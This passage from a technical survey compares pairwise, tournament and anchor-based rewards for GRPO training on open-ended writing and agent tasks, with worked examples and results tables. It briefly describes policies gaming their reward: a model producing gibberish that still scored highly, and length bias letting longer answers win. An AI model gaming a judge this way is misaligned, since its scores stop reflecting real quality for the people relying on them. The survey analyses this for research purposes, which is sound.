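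GRPO's division by the standard deviation then magnifies these small differences, including any noise in them. In *Pref-GRPO*, a paper on image generation, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) show that the training gradient includes a factor of $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If $\sigma$ falls to a tenth, the same gap in scores contributes ten times as much to the gradient. They call the result an *illusory advantage*. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), many GRPO implementations still divide this way by default.

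*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case from training recommendation systems, where the reward was the share of people who had named a recommended item. If only one list in a group contains an item that anyone named, that list gets the same advantage whether one person in 40 named it or all 40 did. In one run, the policy's KL distance from its reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a control on length, stayed stable.

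Comparison should help because a judge that reads two poems together doesn't need a stable scale. If the judge is lenient in one reading, both scores go up and their order stays the same. GRPO makes little use of the scale anyway. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that in a group of two, GRPO's advantages depend only on which answer scored higher.

### Every poem against every other

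Call the eight poems A to H, from best to worst, and suppose for now that the judge always picks the better of two. The most thorough method compares every pair and rewards each poem with its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of poems that } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. Wang, Li and colleagues use this rule for images, and GRPO then turns the win rates into advantages in the usual way:

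| Poem | Wins | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1.00 | +1.53 |
| B | 6 | 0.86 | +1.09 |
| C | 5 | 0.71 | +0.65 |
| D | 4 | 0.57 | +0.22 |
| E | 3 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| F | 2 | 0.29 | −0.65 |
| G | 1 | 0.14 | −1.09 |
| H | 0 | 0.00 | −1.53 |

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count wins rather than using the probability a language model gives for each verdict as the reward. They explain that once a judge has written out its reasoning, the verdict is usually settled, so the probability is near 0 or 1 and is a poor measure of how close the contest was.

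The average win rate in a group is always one half. Eight poems make 28 pairs, and without ties each pair produces one win, so the poems win an average of 3.5 of their 7 comparisons. This average is the same for eight terrible poems early in training and eight good ones later, so it can't show whether the policy is improving. With a verifiable reward, the average is the share of correct answers, so a rising curve shows that the policy is learning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, warn that relative rewards can't show whether training has converged, and they measure progress on an outside benchmark. Jia and colleagues trained a separate scalar reward model only to track their writing model's progress.

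Win rates also lose most of the information about how much better one poem is. Wang, Zhu and colleagues want a reward to preserve both the order of the answers and the size of the gaps between them, and they argue that win counts do. With a consistent judge, though, neighbours in the ranking always differ by one win, whether B is almost as good as A or far worse. Win counts reflect the size of the gaps only if the judge's verdicts on close pairs are sometimes wrong or split. The researchers also recommend a majority vote over eight verdicts per pair, which makes the order more reliable but removes many of those splits.

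GRPO can therefore still amplify meaningless differences when rewards come from comparisons. If eight poems are equally good and the judge picks winners at random, some poems will still win more often than others, and GRPO will scale those differences up to the usual size. Comparisons help only to the extent that they are more accurate than the judge's single scores. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many groups, but if the judge slightly favours longer poems, length may decide most of the close contests, and the longest poem can get a full-sized advantage just for being longer.

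### One random opponent

Comparing all pairs takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight answers and 120 for a group of 16. Jia and colleagues trained their writing model with *Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization* (BRPO), which takes 7 and 15 for the same groups. BRPO picks one answer from the group at random as a temporary reference, and the judge compares each of the others with it. An answer gets +1 if the judge scores it above the reference, and −1 otherwise. BRPO uses these numbers directly as advantages, without subtracting the mean or dividing by the standard deviation.

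| Reference | Poems that get +1 | Poems that get −1 |
|---|---|---|
| C | A, B | C, D, E, F, G, H |
| F | A, B, C, D, E | F, G, H |

Poem D gets the same penalty as H in one draw and the same reward as A in the other. Averaged over all possible opponents, a poem's reward is $2w - 1$, where $w$ is its win rate against the other poems. D wins four of its seven comparisons, so its average reward is +0.14. BRPO therefore estimates the all-pairs result with fewer comparisons but more noise. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *IRPM* that Jia and colleagues did not measure how much this approximation reduces performance.

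Jia and colleagues say that BRPO needs no normalisation because its advantages have an expected value of zero. Their reasoning works when two different poems get a single, decisive verdict. The stronger poem would earn +1 as challenger and the weaker one would earn −1, so the two cancel. But they cancel only on average over the random choice of reference. With C as the reference, the eight advantages add up to −4.

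Counting anything short of a win as −1 makes the advantage negative even on average. The reference can't beat itself, so the formula gives it −1, which lowers the average advantage to −0.125 in a group of eight and −0.0625 in a group of 16. Ties lower it further, because either poem would get −1 as the challenger. If 5% of comparisons are ties, the average falls by about another 0.05.

The effect is much larger when the judge votes more than once, as it did in one version of the writing model. BRPO gives an answer +1 only if it wins every vote, and −1 otherwise. If two poems are equally good and each vote is an independent coin flip, a poem wins both of two votes a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Jia and colleagues leave open whether answers with split votes should get 0 instead. That would bring the expected reward to 0, since equally good poems are as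 likely to win both votes as to lose both.

A negative average reward acts as a constant shift, which in theory does no harm in the long run. The shift makes each answer the policy samples less probable, but over enough samples these effects cancel out. In a finite batch, the shift adds noise, which subtracting the mean is supposed to reduce.

BRPO also limits the imbalance with a filter, which discards a prompt if the absolute value of the summed advantages is more than 0.6 times the group size. For a group of 16, that means a sum of at least 10 or at most −10. The filter is meant to avoid training on comparisons with an unusually strong or weak reference. With our consistent judge, it would discard the group of eight if the reference were A, B or H. In a group of 16, it would discard seven of the 16 possible references. The remaining advantages average exactly zero, even counting the −1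 for the reference itself.

The expected advantage is close to zero when the judge votes once and ties are few, but clearly not when it votes twice on closely matched answers. If the poems are of equal quality and the verdicts are coin flips, the filter discards about 2% of groups of 16 with one vote, but about 46% with two. The groups that remain after two votes have an average advantage of about −0.37.

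### A seeded knockout

A plain knockout tournament needs no more comparisons than BRPO: 7 for a group of eight and 15 for a group of 16. Its weakness is an unlucky draw. If A and B meet in the first round, B goes out immediately and can finish no higher than fifth, which gives it an advantage of −0.22 at best instead of +1.09. ArenaRL reduces this risk by seeding the answers, as tennis tournaments do with players:

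1. The policy writes one answer by always choosing its most probable next token, and samples the other seven with more randomness.
2. The judge compares each of the seven with that first answer, and its scores give a provisional ranking.
3. The top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second-to-last, and so on. Winners advance.
4. Answers rank by how far they got. Average scores from earlier comparisons separate those that went out in the same round.

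Suppose the seeding puts the poems in the order A, C, B, D, E, F, H, G, which wrongly swaps B with C and G with H. In the first round, A beats G, D beats E, C beats H and B beats F. In the semi-finals, A beats D and B beats C, and A then beats B in the final. The knockout still ranks the two best poems, A and B, first and second. Seeding took seven comparisons and the tournament took another seven, or 14 in all. A group of 16 takes 30.

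The best answer gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the others fall at equal steps in between. GRPO's normalisation then produces the same set of advantages as in the table of win rates. Any scale with equal steps would give the same result, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale's starting point and step size. Several of the methods here multiply their rewards by a constant or stretch them to run from −1 to +1, but these differences matter less than which answers the judge compares and how accurately the results recover their order.

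Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on travel planning with each of five formats, always in groups of eight. The last column gives the trained agent's average win rate against answers from strong proprietary models. Before reinforcement learning, the agent's win rate was 16.4%.

| Format | Comparisons for 8 answers | For 16 answers | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
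| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |

The Swiss system runs a fixed number of rounds and pairs answers with the same record in each round. Double elimination gives every answer a second chance after a loss. The single-reference format resembles BRPO, but it ranks the answers by the judge's scores instead of reducing each comparison to +1 or −1, so its result doesn't directly test BRPO.

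The seeded knockout scored 0.4 points below all pairs while using half the comparisons, but that difference is too small to rank the two. They differed much more on individual tasks. The knockout led by 69.9% to 66.3% on finding nearby places and trailed by 16.9% to 23.3% on planning routes, though each task had only 50 test queries. The knockout's lead over double elimination is only 2.3 points, but it is better evidence for seeding because both formats use 14 comparisons.

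ArenaRL also judges each pair it compares in both orders and adds the scores to cancel position bias, which doubles the number of judge calls. A seeded knockout then takes 28 calls for a group of eight answers and 60 for a group of 16, while comparing all pairs would take 56 and 240.

### Running the tournament again

In the simplest version of Tournament-GRPO, Yang and colleagues put the eight answers through a knockout tournament with random pairings. Each win earns a point, so the champion gets three and an answer that loses its first match gets none. To reduce the effect of unlucky draws, the program shuffles the answers, runs the tournament again, and adds up the points. It then rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

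Suppose A wins three tournaments in a row, for 9 points. B meets A in the first round once and gets nothing, but reaches the final in the other two and gets 2 points each time. If the lowest total is 0, A's reward is 1 and B's is 4/9, or 0.44. With one tournament, that bad draw would have put B level with the worst poem. (The rescaling has no effect on the advantages unless some answers break the required format. A separate format reward of 0 or 1 then joins the total, and the rescaling keeps the tournament points from drowning it out.)

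In another version, the judge reads four answers at a time and picks two to advance, until only two remain. This takes only three calls per tournament, but the judge reads more in each call.

The researchers measured the cost of training an agent to write research reports, with eight answers per prompt:

| Source of reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 8 | 11.5 |
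| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 |

The tournament figures are for matches between two answers, and the single-score figures are averages over five methods. One tournament needs fewer calls than single scoring but takes five times as long, so the number of calls is a poor guide to running time. Part of the reason is probably that the judge has to read two long reports in each call, and that a semi-final can't start until the first round is over. Adding more tournaments didn't steadily produce a better agent. After one pass through the training data, three tournaments worked better than four.

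### Keeping old answers as a yardstick

All the methods so far discard their comparisons after each training step. Another option is to keep some answers and compare new ones with them. Jia and colleagues considered using a strong answer from an earlier round as BRPO's reference, but rejected this because the policy would soon improve beyond it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue instead that answers from a fixed model, which they call *anchors*, give a more stable basis for comparison than answers from a changing policy. In one version of their method, an answer's reward is the number of anchors it beats.

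A better policy beats more anchors, so this reward can show progress, which a win rate within the group cannot. But Jia and colleagues' worry also applies here. Once every answer beats every anchor, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

For a group of G answers, anchors save comparisons only if there are fewer than (G − 1)/2 of them. Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to save comparisons, and report that 8 or 16 are enough for substantial gains. But comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing the eight answers with each other takes 28. With 16 answers and eight anchors, the figures are 128 and 120.

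*RankBuffer* (2026) needs fewer judge calls because the judge does more in each one, and it updates its anchors so that the policy doesn't outgrow them. It keeps a separate list of anchors for every prompt, ordered from worst to best. The list starts with four, taken either from a public dataset of ranked answers or from the policy's own first attempts. The judge compares each new answer with all the anchors and places it in the order. If several new answers fall in the same interval, the judge ranks them in one more call.

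Suppose our eight poems land as follows:

| Position | Poems | Further call needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Above the best anchor | A | No |
| Between the third and fourth | B, C | Yes |
| Between the second and third | D, E, F | Yes |
| Between the first and second | G | No |
| Below the worst anchor | H | No |

Placing the poems takes eight calls, and ordering the poems within the crowded intervals takes two more. The rewards then run in equal steps from +1 for A to −1 for H. Afterwards, the program makes A the new top anchor and H the new bottom one. It also adds E, the middle poem of the three in the most crowded interval, as an anchor, which makes the scale finer where most new poems land. The program drops anchors between the top and bottom if they go unused for long enough.

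The reported training run used about nine judge calls per group. RankBuffer used less than half as many judge tokens as the strongest rival ranking method and reached almost the same final performance. The judge also seems to use the anchors as intended. When it was given their labels but not their text, the trained policy's AlpacaEval score fell from 82.8 to 51.9.

The list of anchors provides an indirect measure of progress that win rates do not. By the end of the fourth pass through the data, it had grown to about 7.5 anchors per prompt, and 82% of the anchors in the top tenth of the scale were answers written by the policy that had exceeded the previous best. This is progress only by the judge's standards, so if the judge favours longer answers, the scale will extend towards them.

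### A policy that judges its own answers

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy itself as the judge. The policy writes four answers to each prompt, which make six pairs. It judges each pair four times, twice in each order, for a total of 24 judgments. An answer's reward, before a correction for length, is the number of judgments it wins divided by 24.

The researchers call this a Copeland-style count, after a voting rule that ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat. Copeland's rule gives the same credit for a narrow win as for a landslide. SERL instead counts every judgment, so a 3–1 split gives one answer three wins and the other answer one win. This keeps some information about how close the contest was, which a majority vote would discard.

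Each answer's wins are divided by all 24 judgments, not just the 12 that involve it, so an answer that wins every time gets 0.5 and the group's average is always 0.25. Ordinary win rates always average 0.5. Neither average shows whether the model is improving, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the difference in scale.

The same judgments also produce a reward for judging. A verdict gets +1 for agreeing with the overall ranking and −1 for contradicting it. This encourages consistency, but as with ConsistRM, a bias shared by all the verdicts will look like agreement.

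To correct for length, SERL counts a win only if the two answers differ in length by less than 20% of the loser's length. It then multiplies the win by the loser's length divided by the winner's. If a 110-word poem beats a 100-word poem, it gets 0.91 of a win; if the shorter poem wins, it gets 1.1.

Comparisons outside the limit earn nothing for either answer, but they still count in the divisor. If three poems have 100 words each and the fourth has 60, the fourth gets a reward of 0 whether it wins or loses all 12 of its comparisons. The average length of summaries stayed around 600 tokens with the rule but soon passed 1,000 without it. The rule keeps summaries from growing partly by discouraging answers whose length is unusual for the group, including short ones.

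### Training on pairs, scoring one at a time

Song and colleagues use comparisons to train the judge and single scores to train the policy. Their method, *Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling* (IRPM), starts from ordinary preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The judge reads each answer separately and writes four critiques of it, each ending in a score.

In the version that worked best, a critique of the chosen answer gets +1 if its score is above the *average* score of the rejected answer, and −1 otherwise. A critique of the rejected answer gets +1 if its score is below the chosen answer's average. For example:

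| | Scores | Average | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen poem | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 6.5 | +1, +1, +1, −1 |
| Rejected poem | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 5.5 | −1, +1, +1, +1 |

GRPO then computes advantages separately for each set of four critiques. If annotators strongly preferred the chosen answer, each of its critiques must give it a score at least one point above the rejected answer's average. Under this rule, the critique that gave the chosen poem a 6 would get a reward of −1, as would the one that gave the rejected poem a 6.

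The researchers also tried a smoother reward, based on the Bradley-Terry probability that one score beats the other. It rewarded the judge for pushing the two sets of scores further and further apart, and training eventually collapsed. The simple +1 or −1 reward does not increase with the gap once the order is right.

The finished judge can score eight answers in eight calls. The pairwise judge that Song and colleagues used for comparison needed 32, because it compared each answer with four others. Scoring answers singly was less accurate, however. The largest IRPM judge averaged 77.2% across four benchmarks, against 81.8% for the best pairwise judge in the comparison. Averaging eight scores for every answer raised this to 81.3%, but that takes 64 calls for a group of eight, more than twice the 28 needed to compare every pair once.

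A policy trained with rewards from the IRPM judge did better than one trained with the pairwise judge, but the test used factual and reasoning questions, which have right answers. In open-ended training, the hard case is a group of poems that are all about equally good. IRPM's training data contained few pairs this close in quality, because Song and colleagues removed those for which annotators had only a slight preference. Even on the benchmarks, where most comparisons aren't between near-identical answers, the judge's single scores were tied 8.2% of the time.

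## Do models trained on comparisons produce better work?

A policy trained on comparisons usually ends up better than the model it started from. This is weak evidence for comparisons in particular, because a policy trained on single scores usually improves too. A fair test would train a second copy of the same starting model on the same prompts for just as long, with a judge that reads one answer at a time. Few experiments do this. The baseline often also uses a different judge model or training algorithm, and sometimes its judge reads a different amount of the policy's work.

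### Writing-Zero and its scalar rival

Jia and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-32B-Base to write. They trained one, Writing-Zero, using BRPO with their pairwise judge, and the other using GRPO with a scalar reward model. They then repeated the experiment on an in-house model that they had already fine-tuned to reason and follow instructions, and named the pairwise version Writing-R1.

The first test has 211 user requests. A separate scalar reward model, trained on human preferences about answers to those requests, scores the responses. The second test is WritingBench, a public benchmark that a language model grades.

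| Model | In-house test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Base model, scalar reward | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Base model, pairwise judge (Writing-Zero) | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned model, scalar reward | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned model, pairwise judge (Writing-R1) | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The tests give conflicting results about which reward is better, for both starting models. Jia and colleagues discount the 8.87 because the model that earned it had begun to produce gibberish. That is a good reason to ignore the score, but it also casts doubt on the other WritingBench scores, including Writing-Zero's rise from 6.89 to 8.29. They report no such collapse in the fine-tuned model trained with the scalar reward, which was still slightly ahead on WritingBench.

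The in-house test is more believable. Jia and colleagues found that its scores correlated strongly with human judgments, and Writing-Zero won on it with shorter responses. These averaged 1,292 in length, of which 58 was self-justification, compared with 1,872 and 417 for the scalar-trained copy. Letting the judge vote twice on each comparison raised the score only from 3.84 to 3.86.

People also compared responses on 166 test items. They read Writing-R1's work, not Writing-Zero's:

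| Writing-R1 against | Wins | Ties | Losses | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model it started from | 47 | 106 | 13 | p ≈ 0.00001 |
| The same model trained with the scalar reward | 28 | 120 | 18 | p ≈ 0.18 |

A sign test ignores the ties and gives the probability that a fair coin would split the remaining verdicts at least this unevenly. For 47 to 13, that probability is about 1 in 80,000, so the training clearly improved the model. For 28 to 18, it is nearly 1 in 5, and those 46 verdicts would have had to split at least 31 to 15 to pass the usual 5% threshold. The human comparison therefore does not establish that the pairwise judge is better than the scalar reward. It also doesn't show that the two rewards work equally well, since a sample of 46 verdicts could easily be too small to detect a modest advantage.

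Even a clear win for Writing-R1 would not have shown what caused it, because several things differed and each could have helped or hurt. Its judge was given two answers instead of one, generated written reasoning, and had trained on only a twentieth as many preference pairs. Writing-R1 also used BRPO instead of GRPO.

Oddly, the pairwise judge was less accurate than the scalar model. It agreed with recorded preferences on 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, against 64.7% for the scalar model, and on 54.8% of everyday-writing pairs, against 62.8%. Either accuracy on a fixed set of pairs poorly predicts how well a judge trains a policy, or something other than the judge produced the gain on the in-house test. It may have been easier for the policy to earn undeserved high scores from the scalar model.

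### Reasoning judges against scalar models

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at Alibaba with more human evaluation. They trained a model to continue a story, given its characters, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. They started from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra pretraining on about 30 billion tokens of story text, and fine-tuned it on roughly 5,000 passages from published novels. A 32-billion-parameter judge then wrote an analysis of two continuations and picked one. They converted its verdicts into rewards as in BRPO.

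Annotators compared the stories with those of three rivals on 300 new prompts:

| Rival | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| The same model trained with a scalar reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

With 300 prompts, all of these margins are too large to be due to chance. But the scalar-reward model had another disadvantage, because it was trained without the extra weight that Li and colleagues' method gives to high-confidence mistakes and low-confidence successes. So they built a fairer control that used this weighting with the scalar reward. The full method still beat this control 62.7% of the time.

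That leaves two differences, since the winning judge both compared answers and reasoned about them. It was also much more accurate. On 500 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, it agreed with the experts 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the scalar model and 50% for chance. So Li and colleagues showed that a story model learns more from a reward that tracks expert preferences than from one that barely does. A more accurate scalar model might have closed much of the gap.

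In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the scalar model was more accurate, and human readers found no clear difference between the trained policies. The two results are consistent if the accuracy of the reward matters more than its form, but that is a guess from two experiments with different policies, tasks and readers.

### The same judge, reading one answer or two

The cleanest test of what comparison contributes is to keep the same judge and change only whether it reads answers one at a time or side by side. Three studies did this, all using *rubrics*, which are written lists of criteria for the judge to apply.

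In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge compares all pairs of stories in a group to produce win rates, using a rubric that starts with one criterion and gains another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest.

They trained models with each ingredient, both and neither. GPT-5.2 then compared the stories with the untrained model's on FictionBench, a set of fiction prompts. These are the win rates:

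| | Whole rubric from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| **Single scores** | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| **Pairs** | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Comparing pairs added 12 points with the whole rubric and 18 with the growing one. The growing rubric did not help by itself, but it added about 4 points when combined with pairwise comparison. This is the best evidence that comparison itself can improve creative writing, because the policy, judge and rubric are the same within each column.

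The effect was smaller on two other benchmarks. Pairs added 7 or 8 points to the win rate on Creative Writing v3, and less than 2 points on a benchmark that scores stories out of 100 and checks whether they use the required elements. The order for introducing the criteria made a much bigger difference than pairs did. When Motwani and colleagues tried three other orders, the win rate on Creative Writing v3 ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%. The results also depended on the evaluator. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the fully trained model to the untrained one in 59.2% of comparisons, against 69.3% for GPT-5.2, and gave the trained model a slightly lower rubric score than the untrained one (40.0 against 40.8).

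Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2's figure on FictionBench was similar, at 73.9%, which makes the automatic figures more believable. All three annotators agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. But they only compared the trained model with the untrained one, so their results don't show whether training on pairs works better than training on single scores. The improvement is still large for a small model. On FictionBench, training raised its win rate against the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family from 12.1% to 40.0%.

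Motwani and colleagues also trained models to answer health questions, where comparing pairs of answers worked only slightly better than scoring each answer alone. With the growing rubric, scores on the benchmark HealthBench rose by 13.4% with single scores and 14.6% with pairs. On a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated, the gains were 23.9% and 25.4%. Their explanation is that many health criteria are nearly factual, such as whether a response lists all the side effects of a treatment. A judge can score that without seeing a second answer, but the clarity of a plot is harder to judge without a comparison.

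### Tournaments against rubric scores

Yang and colleagues also changed only the way the judge's verdicts become rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write research reports, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The same large model then graded the reports on Deep Research Bench:

| Reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.1 | – |
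| One overall score, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| A score per criterion, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| A score per criterion, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| All pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments (ten versions) | 41.2 to 52.3 | 46.0 to 55.1 |

GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalises each criterion's scores separately before adding them up. Two other single-score methods stayed below 38.

Yang and colleagues claim a lead of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline. That is the gap between the best tournament and the all-pairs reward after 1,100 steps. But all-pairs is itself a comparison method, and GDPO scored slightly higher, 4.38 points behind the best tournament. More importantly, that tournament was the best of ten. The ten averaged 51.8, only about a point above GDPO, and four of them scored below GDPO.

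Each figure comes from a single training run, and scores fluctuated during training. The tournament that scored best after 600 steps fell from 52.3 to 47.8 by step 1,100, a drop as large as the reported lead. Repeating the experiment could easily change the order at the top of the table.

The evidence for comparison is stronger at the earlier checkpoint. After 600 steps, the all-pairs reward was 3.5 points ahead of the best single-score method. To check that the policies hadn't merely learned the training judge's preferences, Yang and colleagues had another Qwen model grade them. The best single-score policy scored 33.5, the all-pairs policy 35.5, and the four regraded tournament policies between 38.6 and 43.1. On health questions for professionals, the scores were nearly the same: 50.6 for the best single-score method, 51.7 for all pairs, and between 51.1 and 52.5 for tournaments. This matches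 what Motwani and colleagues found in the same field.

*RankBuffer* has the widest comparison of methods. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts for 200 steps with each of five single-score methods and six ranking methods, including their own. They averaged the results over four benchmarks of chat and writing:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.0 |
| Single scores (five methods) | 45.2 to 53.4 |
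| Comparison with fixed answers | 51.6 |
| Tournaments, repeated or seeded | 56.8 and 57.5 |
| All pairs (two versions) | 56.4 and 57.7 |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 |

The best single-score method beat the untrained model by 18 points, and the best ranking method added about 4 more. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning with a usable judge, whether or not the judge compared answers. The extra 4 points look fairly reliable, because five of the six ranking methods beat every single-score method. The sixth compared each answer with seven fixed answers from a public dataset, which the model may surpass during training.

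On WritingBench, the only one of the four benchmarks devoted to writing, the differences were smaller still. The untrained model scored 62.5, the best single-score method 66.1, RankBuffer 67.3, and the better of the two all-pairs versions 68.8. The same model served as judge in both training and testing throughout, so a method that fits the judge's preferences more closely would also score higher.

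### Why ArenaRL's lead is so much larger

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the seeded knockout in ArenaRL, report a far bigger advantage for comparisons over single scores. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on examples of each task, then trained it with GRPO or with ArenaRL. The agent tasks were trip planning (250 test queries) and research reports (100). Two language models, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4, compared each agent's work with answers from strong proprietary models.

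| Training | Trip planning, win rate | Research, win rate | Research, valid answers | Writing, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO with single scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

GRPO did not improve results on trip planning, while ArenaRL more than doubled the win rate. The win rates on research tasks cover only the queries for which the agent produced a valid answer, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on 17 reports. If every failure counted as a loss, GRPO would win about 4% of the time and ArenaRL about 64%. A large part of ArenaRL's advantage is that its agent finishes the task, while the others often ran out of context.

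But ArenaRL's judge received the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, while GRPO's judge received only the answer. The models that graded the test also assessed reasoning and tool use, which ArenaRL had rewarded in training and GRPO had not. A judge that receives the whole process may also be better at teaching an agent to search efficiently and finish on time. The experiment lacks a control in which GRPO's judge scores the full process, one agent at a time.

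Group size also made a big difference. ArenaRL's agent won 20.8% of its trip-planning comparisons with two attempts per query, 32.5% with eight, and the 41.8% shown in the table with 16. With two attempts, its lead over the fine-tuned model was only about 4 points.

The problem with the judges is less likely to affect the writing results, because the policy has no tools to call. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 examples for fine-tuning and another 10,000 for reinforcement learning, then averaged ten scores from three benchmarks. ArenaRL averaged 6.7 points more than GRPO. The gap was larger on literature and the arts (75.0 against 66.8), but there was none on open-ended question answering (79.1 for both), which depends more on what the model already knows. Six of the ten scores come from WritingBench, the benchmark on which gibberish scored 8.87.

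*RankBuffer* also tested ArenaRL's tournament, with the same policy and judge as its single-score methods. The tournament beat GRPO by 4.4 points on average. The tasks are different, so this result doesn't show how much of the 25-point lead on trip planning comes from comparison, but it suggests that a good part of that lead may come from giving the judge a fuller view of the agent's work.

### New algorithms against old ones

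With the same judge, changing the training algorithm can affect results as much as switching from scores to pairs. In *RankBuffer*'s experiment, the five single-score methods differ by up to 8 points, about twice the gap between the best of them and the best ranking method. GDPO was Yang and colleagues' best single-score method after 1,100 steps, but in *RankBuffer*'s experiment it scored 48.6, below plain GRPO's 53.1. A new method can look much better than single-score training in general if its designers compare it with a weak single-score method.

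SERL, in which Qwen3-8B judges its own answers, is a good example of how hard the causes are to separate. Ou and colleagues report that a few dozen training steps raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 52.4% to 59.9%. They also compared SERL with three earlier ways for a model to train on its own judgments. In the last two columns, GPT-4o compared SERL's work with the rival's:

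| Rival | How it judges | Rival on AlpacaEval | SERL's win rate, stories | SERL's win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | Single scores | 51.3% | 55.2% | 59.5% |
| Meta-Rewarding | Single scores, and also trains the judge | 54.7% | 56.7% | 59.2% |
| Online-DPO | Pairs | 54.1% | 50.5% | 55.2% |

SERL beat both single-score methods on stories and drew with the pairwise method, Online-DPO. Its advantage over the single-score methods could come from using pairs, from training on fresh answers, or from both. The single-score methods collect a large batch of answers, score them, and then train on the resulting preferences, so the policy learns from answers generated by an older version of itself. SERL and Online-DPO both learn from answers generated by the current policy.

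On AlpacaEval, SERL scored almost 6 points higher than Online-DPO, the other method that uses pairs. Online-DPO scored less than 3 points above Self-Rewarding and slightly below Meta-Rewarding. Much of SERL's lead over Online-DPO comes from details of its method. Without the reward for consistent judging, SERL's score fell from 59.9% to 54.5%, and without swapping the order of the answers it fell to 54.0%, not far above the untrained model.

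Ou and colleagues also used GRPO to train a model with a reward that needs no judge, the word overlap (ROUGE-L) between its summaries and human-written ones. GPT-4o preferred SERL's summaries to this model's 99.2% of the time. The ROUGE-trained summaries were about a fifth as long, so the preference may only reflect a bias towards fuller summaries. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of making an open-ended task checkable by matching a single reference.

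### Which results people have checked

People compared the policies' work in three of the seven studies. The table also lists what separated each method from its closest single-score rival:

| Study | Differences from the single-score rival | Human comparison of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Pairs, written reasoning, the judge's training data, the algorithm | 166 items, against the starting model and the scalar-trained one |
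| Li and colleagues | Pairs, written reasoning | 300 prompts, against both kinds of rival |
| Motwani and colleagues | Pairs | 500 pairs of stories, against the untrained model only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ranking, how much the judge reads | Only to check the evaluators, which agreed with people 73.9% of the time |
| Ou and colleagues | Pairs, the algorithm | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Ranking | None |
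| *RankBuffer* | Ranking | None |

There is good evidence that people prefer stories from a model trained on comparisons to stories from the same model before that training. The evidence that comparisons work better than single scores is weaker. The studies that isolate this effect measured it with language models, which may share tastes with the judges that supplied the rewards. Two other studies had human readers evaluate a rival model trained on single scores, but they also changed the judge, so they can't show whether comparison itself made the difference.

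NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super with the largest system of this kind, but how much the pairwise judge improved the model's answers is unknown. NVIDIA used the judge throughout the main reinforcement-learning stage, and again as the primary reward in a final stage that ran on 576 GPUs, with 16 responses to each of 128 prompts per step. It evidently thought the judge was worth a great deal of computing time, but its documentation of the final stage gives no scores from before and after. Such scores would miss part of the judge's effect anyway, because the judge had already influenced the model in the main stage.

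## How does an open-ended task become a multiple-choice question?

The policies described so far learned by writing answers, each of which a judge or reward model rated. Zhang and colleagues at Baidu replace most of this writing with choosing between finished answers. They call their method VMR-RLVR (VMR stands for "verifiable multiple-choice reformulation"), and they hope that a model that learns to recognise good answers will also write better ones.

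### From a preference pair to A and B

As described earlier, the policy sees a preference pair as options A and B, in random order, and earns 1 for picking the recorded favourite and 0 otherwise. It reasons in writing before it gives its letter. Training maximises

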